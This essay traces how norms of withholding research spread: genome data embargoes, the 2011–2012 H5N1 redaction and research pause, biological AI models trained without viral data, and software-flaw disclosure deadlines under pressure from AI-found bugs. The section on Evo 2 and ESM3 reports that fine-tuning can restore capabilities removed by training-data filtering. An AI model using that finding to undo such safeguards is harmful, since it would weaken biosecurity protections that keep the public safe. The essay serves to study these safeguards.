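*Prepublication Data Sharing* (2009), a summary by NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, adds that the statement extended early release to other kinds of biological data, including tissue banks and case-control studies. Some projects adopted the new procedure quickly. The pig genome consortium published a marker paper, *Pig genome sequence*, that cites the statement and lists the consortium's planned analyses. The *usage policy* of MusaBase, a banana genome database, copies the rule that users should let producers publish the first global analyses.

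The Toronto participants had seen many papers by outsiders using unpublished data, and thought these papers had rarely affected the producers' own later publications. If they were right, producers gave up less by sharing than they feared. But most of the participants were already committed to sharing. Gitter (2011) observed that many smaller projects still did not share the vast amounts of data they produced.

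### An embargo with a signature and a date

Some human genetic data is too private to post openly. The NIH keeps much of it in the Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP), which only approved researchers can access. This let the NIH make access conditional on letting the data's producers publish first, which had been a courtesy. Its first plan gave the scientists who submitted a study nine months in which only they could publish on it. Researchers said this was too short to analyze such complex data, and the NIH extended it to 12 months, according to The Scientist's *NIH genetic database "a good start"*.

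To get access to the data, a researcher describes the planned work, and an official who can legally bind the institution signs the request. The researcher agrees not to submit a manuscript or give a talk on the data before the embargo date. A published paper is then easy to check because it is dated and should name its dataset. The NIH also knows who has each dataset. Neither advantage exists when a laboratory may be withholding a result it found by itself.

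In the best-known breach, a 2009 paper in PNAS on the genetics of addiction used data from the Study of Addiction: Genetics and Environment (SAGE) before the embargo on them had ended. The paper was retracted.

An entry in the NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations*, which includes no names, appears to describe the same case. The NIH suspended the researcher from all dbGaP data for six months, had the downloaded data destroyed, and asked the researcher's institution to explain what happened. The NIH also quickly published an editorial in the same journal on the importance of embargoes.

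The list covers 38 violations from 2007 to July 2018, and five of them (13%) concerned early publication.

| What happened | What the NIH did |
|---|---|
| Paper published early; probably the SAGE case | Six-month suspension, data destroyed, institution's report, editorial |
| Another paper published early | Six-month suspension for the user and a collaborator, data destroyed, journal told |
| Early conference talk | Six-month suspension, data destroyed |
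| Abstract submitted early by a trainee | Abstract withdrawn before the meeting |
| Manuscript submitted early because the data's producer had set the embargo at zero months by mistake | Embargo waived with the producer's permission, default changed to 12 months |

Only three of the five breaches reached an audience, and one of the other two was not the user's fault. By July 2018, the NIH had approved 42,292 requests for data, or roughly 8,500 for each embargo incident. The true rate of breaches was probably higher, because some embargoes would have expired before a user had anything to publish, and the NIH could count only the cases it learned about. It learned of the trainee's abstract because the trainee asked how to acknowledge the data, and of the mistaken embargo because the producer reported it. Still, producers have good reason to notice a rival's paper on their own data, so the NIH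 is unlikely to have missed many published breaches.

Six months was also the longest suspension on the list. The NIH gave the same penalty to a user whose upload let three unapproved people download restricted data. Most users who did research outside their approved purpose got three months.

### Where the custom is weak

Anyone can download most nonhuman genomes for free without signing an agreement. Nanda and Kowalczuk (2014), in *Unpublished genomic data*, call the Bermuda, Fort Lauderdale and Toronto rules "gentlemen's agreements" and describe how one failed. Their journal, *BMC Genomics*, published a comparison of 103 fungal genomes, then learned that some of the genomes were unpublished and that the comparison's authors had not told the producers about their plans. Only two genomes were under a specific embargo, but the authors agreed to remove those and seven others from the analysis.

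In the journal's experience, such problems usually came to light during peer review, but this one did not. Nanda and Kowalczuk say that editors and reviewers can't be expected to know the conditions on every genome, and they put the main responsibility on the data's users. That seems reasonable for a paper on two or three genomes, but it is much harder to apply to a study that combines thousands of datasets. Amann, Baichoo and colleagues point out in *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019) that public databases have no comprehensive automatic way to track which datasets have been published.

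The fungal case also shows how unclear the limits are. The paper compared how well different fungi can break down plant cell walls. That may be a global analysis of the fungi as a group, but it is hardly one of any single genome. A producer who had planned to write about the same enzymes would disagree. Marker papers help only if they are specific, but producers have an incentive to list every analysis they might want to do.

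The Fort Lauderdale agreement set no end date for users' restraint, and the Toronto statement only recommended a one-year limit. Nanda and Kowalczuk report embargoes of up to 24 months. Amann and colleagues describe some lead scientists who claim first or even exclusive rights to further analyses after publishing their own papers. Without an end date, a producer who is slow to publish can keep everyone else waiting, and users can reasonably wonder whether the producer will ever finish.

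Some database managers would rather not rely on users' courtesy. *The Sequenced Angiosperm Genomes and Genome Databases*, a survey of resources on flowering plants, suggests letting visitors search a genome without downloading it, or limiting access to registered academics. Either measure would make a breach harder, but would also remove much of the openness that was the aim of the Bermuda meeting.

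### Do funders still use embargoes?

Funders have moved away from embargoes since about 2013, though some still use them. That year the NIH proposed to open genomic data within six months of submission or when a journal accepted the first paper, whichever came first, according to BioCentury's *NIH publishes draft policy on genomic data sharing*. This resembles the six-month head start of 1992. A 12-month embargo lets rivals start work on the first day but makes them wait a year to publish, whereas a six-month delay keeps the data from them at first and then lets them compete with the producer to publish.

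By 2019, ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, had dropped its nine-month moratorium on use of its data. Amann and colleagues wanted to go further and allow unrestricted use of all public genomic data except sensitive human data. They argued that the Fort Lauderdale agreement contradicted itself, and that outsiders with better methods could now often publish before the producers. They thought producers should get credit through citable datasets and be promoted for generating data.

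But embargoes were still common where users had to sign an access agreement. *Benefits and barriers in the design of harmonized access agreements*, a 2019 review of seven data access agreements, found that four gave the project the first chance to publish global analyses. It is unclear how many funders still impose embargoes in 2025 and 2026.

### Why rivals accepted the bargain

Many genome scientists produce data for one project and use other people's for the next. Nanda and Kowalczuk describe them as "essentially in the same boat". A group that publishes ahead of a producer this year may need the same courtesy next year, which makes the situation a repeated game. This reason to wait is weaker for computational biologists who only analyze other people's data, since nobody can retaliate against them in kind.

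The alternative was also worse for users. The legal scholar Jorge Contreras, quoted in WashU's *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*, said that without a compromise between producers and users, shared bodies of data would not get created. Waiting a year to publish a global analysis is a small sacrifice for a user if the data would otherwise have stayed private for that year. Amann and colleagues could ask for more because many funders already required data release by 2019, so users no longer had to concede as much to get it.

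Funders had more power over producers than over users. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could make centres release data by threatening their grants or their place in the project, but users they didn't fund could ignore them. Signed access agreements gave the NIH power over those users too. Someone who breaks a 12-month embargo gains at most a year's head start on one dataset and loses access to all dbGaP datasets for six months. That might tempt a group that needs dbGaP only once, but a group that uses it regularly would lose more than it gained.

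Journals can take away even the one-time gain from publishing early by retracting the paper. Retraction removes most of the credit the scientist wanted and leaves the data's producers free to publish their own analysis. But retracting a paper that reveals a dangerous method, even the next day, would not prevent the harm.

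## Why has withholding of dangerous biological data spread so little?

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper on altering H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it spread more easily between mammals. A retraction could not have made the details secret again once they were published. Both groups, the journals and the US government agreed to leave out the most sensitive details, but the agreement lasted only about three months. More recently, a few developers of AI models for biology have kept data on dangerous viruses out of their training sets, but not many others have done the same.

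### Why the redaction failed and the pause held

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that others could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over the two papers. Officials still asked for its opinion, and in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without key details, which would go only to researchers who needed them. The researchers and both journals agreed. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked. Journals didn't always go along with such requests. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published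 a paper on a possible attack on the milk supply after a government department had asked it not to.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also announced a 60-day pause on research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to give governments and scientists time to discuss what to do.

At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication instead of redaction. The US government then asked its board to review revised versions of both papers. At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

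Redaction had depended on someone deciding who was entitled to the details and then sending them out. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on". That reluctance is understandable, because the people who could use the details worked in many countries, and an agency that chose among them would probably be blamed for any leak and any refusal that looked unfair. The NIH was already vetting scientists who wanted human genetic data from dbGaP, but mainly to protect the privacy of the people the data described, and it did not have to judge whether an applicant might start a pandemic. The Dutch government made matters harder by asking for an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

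The board reversed its position partly because of the practical trouble, but it also now thought the work less dangerous than it had first seemed, after the authors clarified how easily their viruses spread. Murdock and Koepsell add that members had considered new epidemiological data and classified security information, and were influenced by a new government policy on risky research. It is hard to say how the vote would have gone if a system for sharing the details had existed. Six members opposed full publication of one paper even without one, so a few more might have joined them.

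The pause needed no such system because researchers only had to refrain from certain experiments, and they knew which ones. Each signatory lost time, but so did the competitors who had signed, and the two leading groups already had their results. The signatories informally extended the pause when the 60 days ended. After about ten months, three leading flu researchers called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for it and others were close. The original 39 signatories and one new one ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began.

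Goodwill may not have been the only reason the pause lasted so long. NIH-funded scientists were waiting for new funding rules, so by late 2012 some of them would have risked their grants by starting again. Strictly speaking, the pause also restricted research rather than publication. It delayed new results, but the earlier ones were published months before it ended.

### Deciding before the experiment

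After 2012, US policy concentrated on which experiments to fund. A February 2013 framework set seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible, and one was that researchers would share their findings broadly. So if a project's results looked too dangerous to share, the government was supposed to refuse it money. A wider policy, covering 15 pathogens and toxins, did keep voluntary redaction as an option, alongside classifying the work or ending its funding.

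A good argument for acting this early is that a finished manuscript is very hard to contain, as cryptographers found when Merkle's paper passed from colleague to colleague. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board voted. Redaction could have protected the method, but everyone in the field already knew the result was possible.

Both policies applied only to research the government paid for. Murdock and Koepsell report that Fouchier said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with European Union money. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States could classify only its own research. He thought the solution had to be voluntary action by life scientists around the world.

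Journals had done little to prepare for dual-use papers. The bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life science journals, and 155 replied. About 12 of those had a written policy on such papers, and about nine had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

Withholding may have failed to become a custom because so few cases arise. When researchers screened 3,444 progress reports submitted to the NIH in 2009, they flagged only 2.9% as having dual-use potential. They also screened 734 research registrations and flagged 1.6% as possibly of serious concern, but on closer review found nothing in those that people could readily use to harm the public. The cryptographers' scheme handled enough papers to give both sides practice. Most biology editors may never see a paper like Fouchier's, and an editor who does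 has no routine to follow and little prospect that a rival journal will show the same restraint in return.

### Training AI models without viruses

AI has given biologists something new to withhold. A genomic language model learns by predicting the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as the model behind a chatbot learns from text. It can then estimate what a mutation will do or propose new sequences. Other models learn from proteins in a similar way.

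The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, developed Evo 2, a genomic model that anyone can download, with the chipmaker Nvidia and researchers at Stanford and other universities. The model learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026). But its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They said in February 2025 that they wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", as quoted in Iraola Iribarren's *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*.

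The company EvolutionaryScale did something similar with the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In both cases, the developers withheld a model that had learned from the viral sequences, but the sequences themselves stayed in open databases.

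The omissions weakened the models where the developers intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and Evo 2 poorly predicted the fitness of viruses that infect humans. A later study of another family of models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), found that this kind of protection is not durable, because further training can restore the lost performance.

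How much a developer gives up by excluding data depends on what the model is for. Evo 2 covers all of life, so its developers could leave out one group of viruses and still have a widely useful model. A group that wants to predict which flu strains will evade a vaccine cannot leave out viruses, because its model has to learn from them.

### How many developers use safeguards?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, surveyed 1,196 biological AI models released from September 2024 to about the beginning of 2026, judging by the newest models it names. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among frontier language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and 1.4% among the rest.

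These percentages fit 21 of 22 frontier language models and 17 of 1,174 others. About six of the 17 had filtered their training data. Epoch AI gives Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 as examples, which leaves perhaps four others.

A safeguard here means any measure to reduce potential harm, including selecting training data, filtering a model's output, and limiting who can use it. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked. An AI model extracted the information from most of the papers, and Epoch AI's staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, so the survey is more likely to have missed safeguards than to have counted false ones. It also provides little information about models that drug companies build for their own use.

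A bigger problem with the 1.4% figure is that many of the models probably don't need safeguards. Nearly half the database consists of tools for designing proteins and small molecules, which are mostly useful for work like drug development. If only one in ten of the 1,174 models posed a serious risk, and all 17 safeguards were on those, about 14% of the risky models would have a safeguard, which is still far below 95%.

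Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how developers distribute their models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can check each request and answer, and nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards use such filters. A university group that posts its code online can't do this, because people run the model on their own computers. In the survey, 58% of models came with open code for running them, while under 4% were available only through an interface the developer controls.

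AI companies and universities also have different incentives. AI companies already limit access to their models for commercial reasons, so adding a biological safeguard changes fairly little for them. OpenAI goes further and offers some of its biology capabilities only to approved partners. Universities, which built most of the biological models, depend on other scientists using and citing their work. Few of them seem to have considered misuse, since only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models. Still, Evo 2 came partly from a university and went through risk checks before its release, so academic developers can assess risk if they want to.

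Developers who want to withhold dangerous biological data may not know what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous and were making their "best guess". Even a sympathetic rival would find the practice hard to copy, because it would have to repeat the guesswork.

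Persuading hundreds of groups one by one may not be necessary, because the few developers whose models others adapt have disproportionate influence. About a fifth of the models in the survey are adaptations of existing ones, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

Epoch AI itself withheld the safeguard information when it published its database, and it invites researchers with a legitimate interest to request that information by email. This is roughly the arrangement that no agency would take on for the H5N1 papers, though a mistake by Epoch AI would do much less damage.

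### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues, including Pannu, proposed controlling the most dangerous data before any developer gets it. Their proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of use |
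| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as the ability to jump between species | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as transmissibility | Approved uses, with secure computing |
| 4 | Changes that make potentially pandemic human viruses worse | Users screened in advance, with secure computing |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. For the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing facility that holds the data, and take away only results the facility had checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Nobody has yet done it for large AI training runs, and it would be expensive, so under the proposal Congress would pay for a shared facility.

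The controls would cover only newly created data, since files already downloaded around the world can't be recalled. The viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data would therefore stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous capabilities need data connecting a virus's genes to its behavior, which is expensive to produce. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if sequences turn out to be enough. In that case, controls on new data would come too late for much of the risk.

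Support for the levels is less definite than the news coverage suggests. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues write that the researchers endorsed data controls, at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. That meeting took place in 2025, before the five levels were published. Researchers can easily agree that some data need protection but disagree about which. The meeting produced 27 statements, each needing endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

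Advocates of open science, some of whom object even to embargoes on genome data, have reasons to resist withholding. Restricted data are harder to check and build on, and access can be slow and unpredictable. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that NIH committees can take months to rule on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some rulings arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, which would help if the committees had enough staff to meet the deadlines.

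A harder objection is that levels 3 and 4 would restrict data on how a virus's mutations affect transmission and immunity, which scientists everywhere need when a new virus is spreading. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to make that decision quickly. The data may be most valuable in the first weeks, when it isn't yet clear how serious the outbreak is.

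Bloomfield and colleagues do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. They consider complete self-regulation inappropriate for dangerous biological data and want Congress to create an independent board whose rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. If Congress is slow, they want the NIH or similar agencies abroad to write the first rules.

The levels were still a proposal in late March, when Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed them in Lawfare, and no funder or major database appears to have adopted them since. Other proposals would restrict AI models rather than data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to base access to a biological AI tool on how risky the tool is. Trump and colleagues propose that developers withhold a worrying new model until a specific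 condition is met, such as an independent audit or an update to the screening of DNA orders. They warn against sharing it only with a small circle of firms and national partners in the meantime, because the relevant experts are scattered across universities, hospitals and public health laboratories. Whoever runs such a scheme will have to choose which of those experts get access, a job nobody wanted in 2012.

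Data controls also offer little to the laboratories that would have to apply them. A genome embargo at least benefits the group that did the sequencing. A group that puts its virus data at level 3 gets extra paperwork and probably fewer citations, while everyone shares the added safety. If a laboratory in another country posts similar data openly, most of that safety disappears. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

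## How did the 90-day rule for software flaws spread, and why is it weakening?

Computer security researchers regularly find flaws that would let a stranger take over other people's machines. Many of them tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a fix, and then publish the details. They usually know whom to tell, whereas nobody could settle who should receive the details of the H5N1 papers. The usual wait became 90 days. This practice spread among competing companies without a treaty or a regulator, and lasted more than ten years before AI tools began to undermine it in 2026.

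### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Some researchers think nobody should publish a flaw until a fix is ready, since the details would mostly help attackers. But a company that expects silence has little reason to hurry, and attackers may already know about the flaw. Other researchers would publish at once, which embarrasses the company into acting and lets users take precautions, but leaves them exposed until there is a patch.

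Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before telling the public. In its older form, the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) chose when to make the flaw public. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. A deadline is a compromise in which the researcher keeps the details private at first but tells the vendor the date they will be published, whether or not there is a fix.

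Google's Project Zero started in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In February 2015, Google defended this policy by pointing to other organizations' deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports between researchers and vendors, allowed 45 days. Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120. Google called its 90-day deadline "middle-of-the-road" and extended it to the rest of the company.

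The early disputes Google describes were largely about timing. One vendor's monthly update was due two days after its deadline. Google responded in 2015 by adding a grace period. If a vendor had scheduled a patch for release within 14 days after the deadline, Google would wait for it.

Some vendors also objected to Google publishing details soon after a patch came out, when many users hadn't installed it. Tim Willis of Project Zero disagreed, because attackers already had the information, but the team compromised. In 2020 it tried keeping every report private for the full 90 days, even if the fix came early. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after each fix that met the deadline to publish details.

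### Google's own figures

Most of the evidence that the deadline worked comes from Google. By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws that its Project Zero team had reported, 85% of them within 90 days. Google gave a higher figure, 95%, for the 73 flaws that had been both reported and fixed since the start of October 2014. That figure makes vendors look faster than they were, because it leaves out flaws reported in those four and a half months that vendors had not yet fixed, including many of the slow ones.

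Paganini (2022), in *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*, quotes more complete figures from the company, covering 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still open. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years.

By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 reports since it introduced the 14-day grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 (3%) without a patch. Its totals imply that before the grace period, it had published 35 of 204 flaws (17%) without a patch. The share fixed within 90 days was therefore about the same over the following decade as in early 2015, and the 14 extra days account for most of the drop in flaws published without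 a patch. Some vendors may have used those days only because they were available.

None of these figures shows how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of its success may have come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws that other researchers reported. Its best evidence of a wider benefit is that one vendor responded to the policy by issuing security updates twice as often.

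### Why other teams copied the rule

The number of teams that copied Google is unclear. In 2015 the company invited other researchers to use its policy word for word. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* said that many teams modelled their policies on Project Zero's, but named only Facebook's, which followed in September 2020. Anthropic also adopted a 90-day deadline. By 2022 Google considered policies like this the de facto industry standard.

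The rule could spread partly because a team could adopt it alone. Joliot would keep silent about fission only if every capable laboratory did the same. But a security researcher who waited 90 days lost out only if someone else found and published the same flaw first, which until recently was fairly unlikely. The first teams to set deadlines therefore risked little, even if their rivals didn't follow.

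Finders also lost little credit by waiting. The details would come out under the finder's name, usually within a few months, because the deadline kept the vendor from postponing publication indefinitely. Genome producers, by contrast, could keep other scientists waiting for years if they never finished their own papers.

The deadline didn't need an enforcer either. If a vendor did nothing, the researcher published, which the researcher had wanted to do anyway, so the threat was believable. Publishing an unfixed flaw could still hurt users, but Project Zero argued that publishing a few hardly helped attackers. Each flaw was usually only part of what an attack required, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably find other flaws. This argument was reasonable when attackers had to do most of that work themselves.

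Google also applied the deadline to its own products, which accounted for 60 of the 376 reports from 2019 to 2021, compared with 96 for Microsoft's and 85 for Apple's. If Google had exempted itself, its competitors could have dismissed the policy as a way of embarrassing them. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five exceptions in 12 years, the longest of which gave vendors 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

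### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Each notice lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details.

Willis explained that many of the team's recent reports concerned components, such as chipsets, that other companies build into their products. The supplier may have a fix long before those companies pass it on to users, so the notice alerts the companies to expect one.

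A Project Zero notice reveals much less than Google's announcement of its quantum circuits did, because people already assume that any large program contains undiscovered flaws. Willis called such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notices may become riskier as AI tools get better at searching the named product for flaws, but Project Zero has continued to publish them.

### Dirty Frag and the Linux kernel's new rule

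By the spring of 2026, many people were using AI models to search the same software for flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in April, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports of these flaws to the projects Stanley worked on. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop keeping those flaws secret.

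A case in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, soon showed how short an embargo could be. A flaw called Copy Fail became public around the beginning of May. According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), researcher Hyunwoo Kim realized that the fixes were insufficient and shared a patch the same day. Following normal kernel practice, Kim posted it publicly without drawing attention to its importance. Only the Linux security engineers on a closed list knew how serious the problem was, and they had agreed to say nothing for a few days.

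Someone outside the list noticed the patch, worked out what it was for and made it public. The engineers treated the embargo as over and released the details of the flaw, known as Dirty Frag. They might not have kept it secret for long anyway, because a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim.

AI also makes it harder to hide a fix among thousands of ordinary changes. In a quick test described in the post, three AI models all identified Kim's patch as a security fix. When given only the changed lines of code, one model rated this as certain, one as probable and one as unlikely. Each model was run only once, and the test included no harmless patches for comparison, so it shows little about how reliable the models are. But an attacker could cheaply run the same check on every change to the kernel.

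On May 6, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed that kernel developers treat any security flaw found by AI as public. He argued that a flaw someone could find with more or less standard AI tools was not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed and complained about the number of duplicate reports. He added that AI companies train their models on what users and models write, so one user's discovery becomes available to others. Stanley had also worried about this. Discoveries may spread this way, but duplicates would occur without it because similar models searching the same code will often find the same flaws.

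Peisach (2026), in *explain what is and is not a security bug*, objected in the same discussion that although anyone could in theory find such a flaw by looking for it, a public report alerts people who weren't looking. The publicity for Dirty Frag included a dedicated web address, though according to Peisach there was no patch (presumably none that users could install yet). Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, because a program contains only a finite number of flaws.

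Torvalds's view largely prevailed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". The person reporting the flaw describes it openly but withholds the reproducer, the code that triggers it, unless a maintainer asks for it privately. For other flaws, the kernel team can still delay releasing a fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

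Whether the rule is wise depends on how many AI-found flaws are found by someone else within days. If most are, an embargo mainly excludes people who could help fix them. If only a few are, the rule gives attackers much information they would otherwise lack. The share of AI-assisted reports that are duplicates would help settle this. The rule also relies on honesty, because researchers who prefer to report privately can leave out that they used AI.

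Other projects may be moving the same way. In May, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) replied to Stanley that the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seemed to agree. These programs help translate website names into network addresses.

### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a serious flaw, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how an attacker could use it. The security team struggled to choose between several fixes, all with drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly.

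The flaw became urgent on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif showed that attackers could use it to take control of servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it two weeks later. The flaw was already public by the kernel developers' reasoning, but ten weeks passed before the news got out.

Calif and OpenAI may have been unusually well equipped to find the flaw. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that Calif was working in an OpenAI program that gave open-source projects access to its restricted security models. So two teams finding a flaw on the same day doesn't necessarily mean that attackers with ordinary tools are close behind.

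The developers planned to release patches for this flaw and a related one on October 21. The day before, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identifiers, the range of affected versions, and a claim that attackers could take over servers. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, notes that even these facts can help attackers. (The PHP Foundation says the leak came two days before the target date, so the developers may have brought the release forward.) The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

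Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard had shipped fixes before the official release, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up and that shipping early was wrong.

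Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If that is right, someone may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from one of the many people who knew. A company that ships a fix early protects its own customers but may show attackers how to harm other companies' customers. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo, partly because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks.

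Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. Large-scale attacks began shortly after the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). But nine days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The leak may even have helped a little by giving defenders most of a day to prepare.

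Details of another critical PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, and the developers were still preparing the fix on November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they patched seven critical flaws later that day, including one that an October fix had only partly repaired.

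### Google and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, with no grace period. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team had considered a modest cut for 2022, according to ITPro, but kept the 90-day deadline until AI forced it to plan shorter ones.

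Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use AI to turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for 30 days after a fix does little good. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

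The table shows when details normally become public under each policy, counted in days from the report. The last column assumes the vendor arranged a grace period if one was available.

| Project Zero's policy | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 80 | Fixed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | About 20 | About 80 | 100 or later |
| 2020 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 110 | 120 |
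| Since November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| From February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| From January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

For now, the new policy keeps quickly fixed flaws private for longer, but it is much harder on slow vendors. If vendors kept working at their 2015 to 2025 pace, about 15% of flaws would become public without a fix under the new 90-day policy, compared with 3% before. The shorter deadlines would raise that share. In Google's figures for 2019 to 2021, fixes took an average of 70 days for Apple's iOS and 72 for Android. Google's Chrome browser averaged 29.9 days, just under the limit planned for 2028. Vendors can now use AI to write fixes too, so they may well be faster.

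Three days after Project Zero announced its cut, Anthropic announced a steeper one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 to fix all others, down from 90, for reports sent from January 1, 2027. The company said that flaws were being rediscovered more often as AI models improved, though it gave no figures, and that it no longer believed a flaw would stay private for months.

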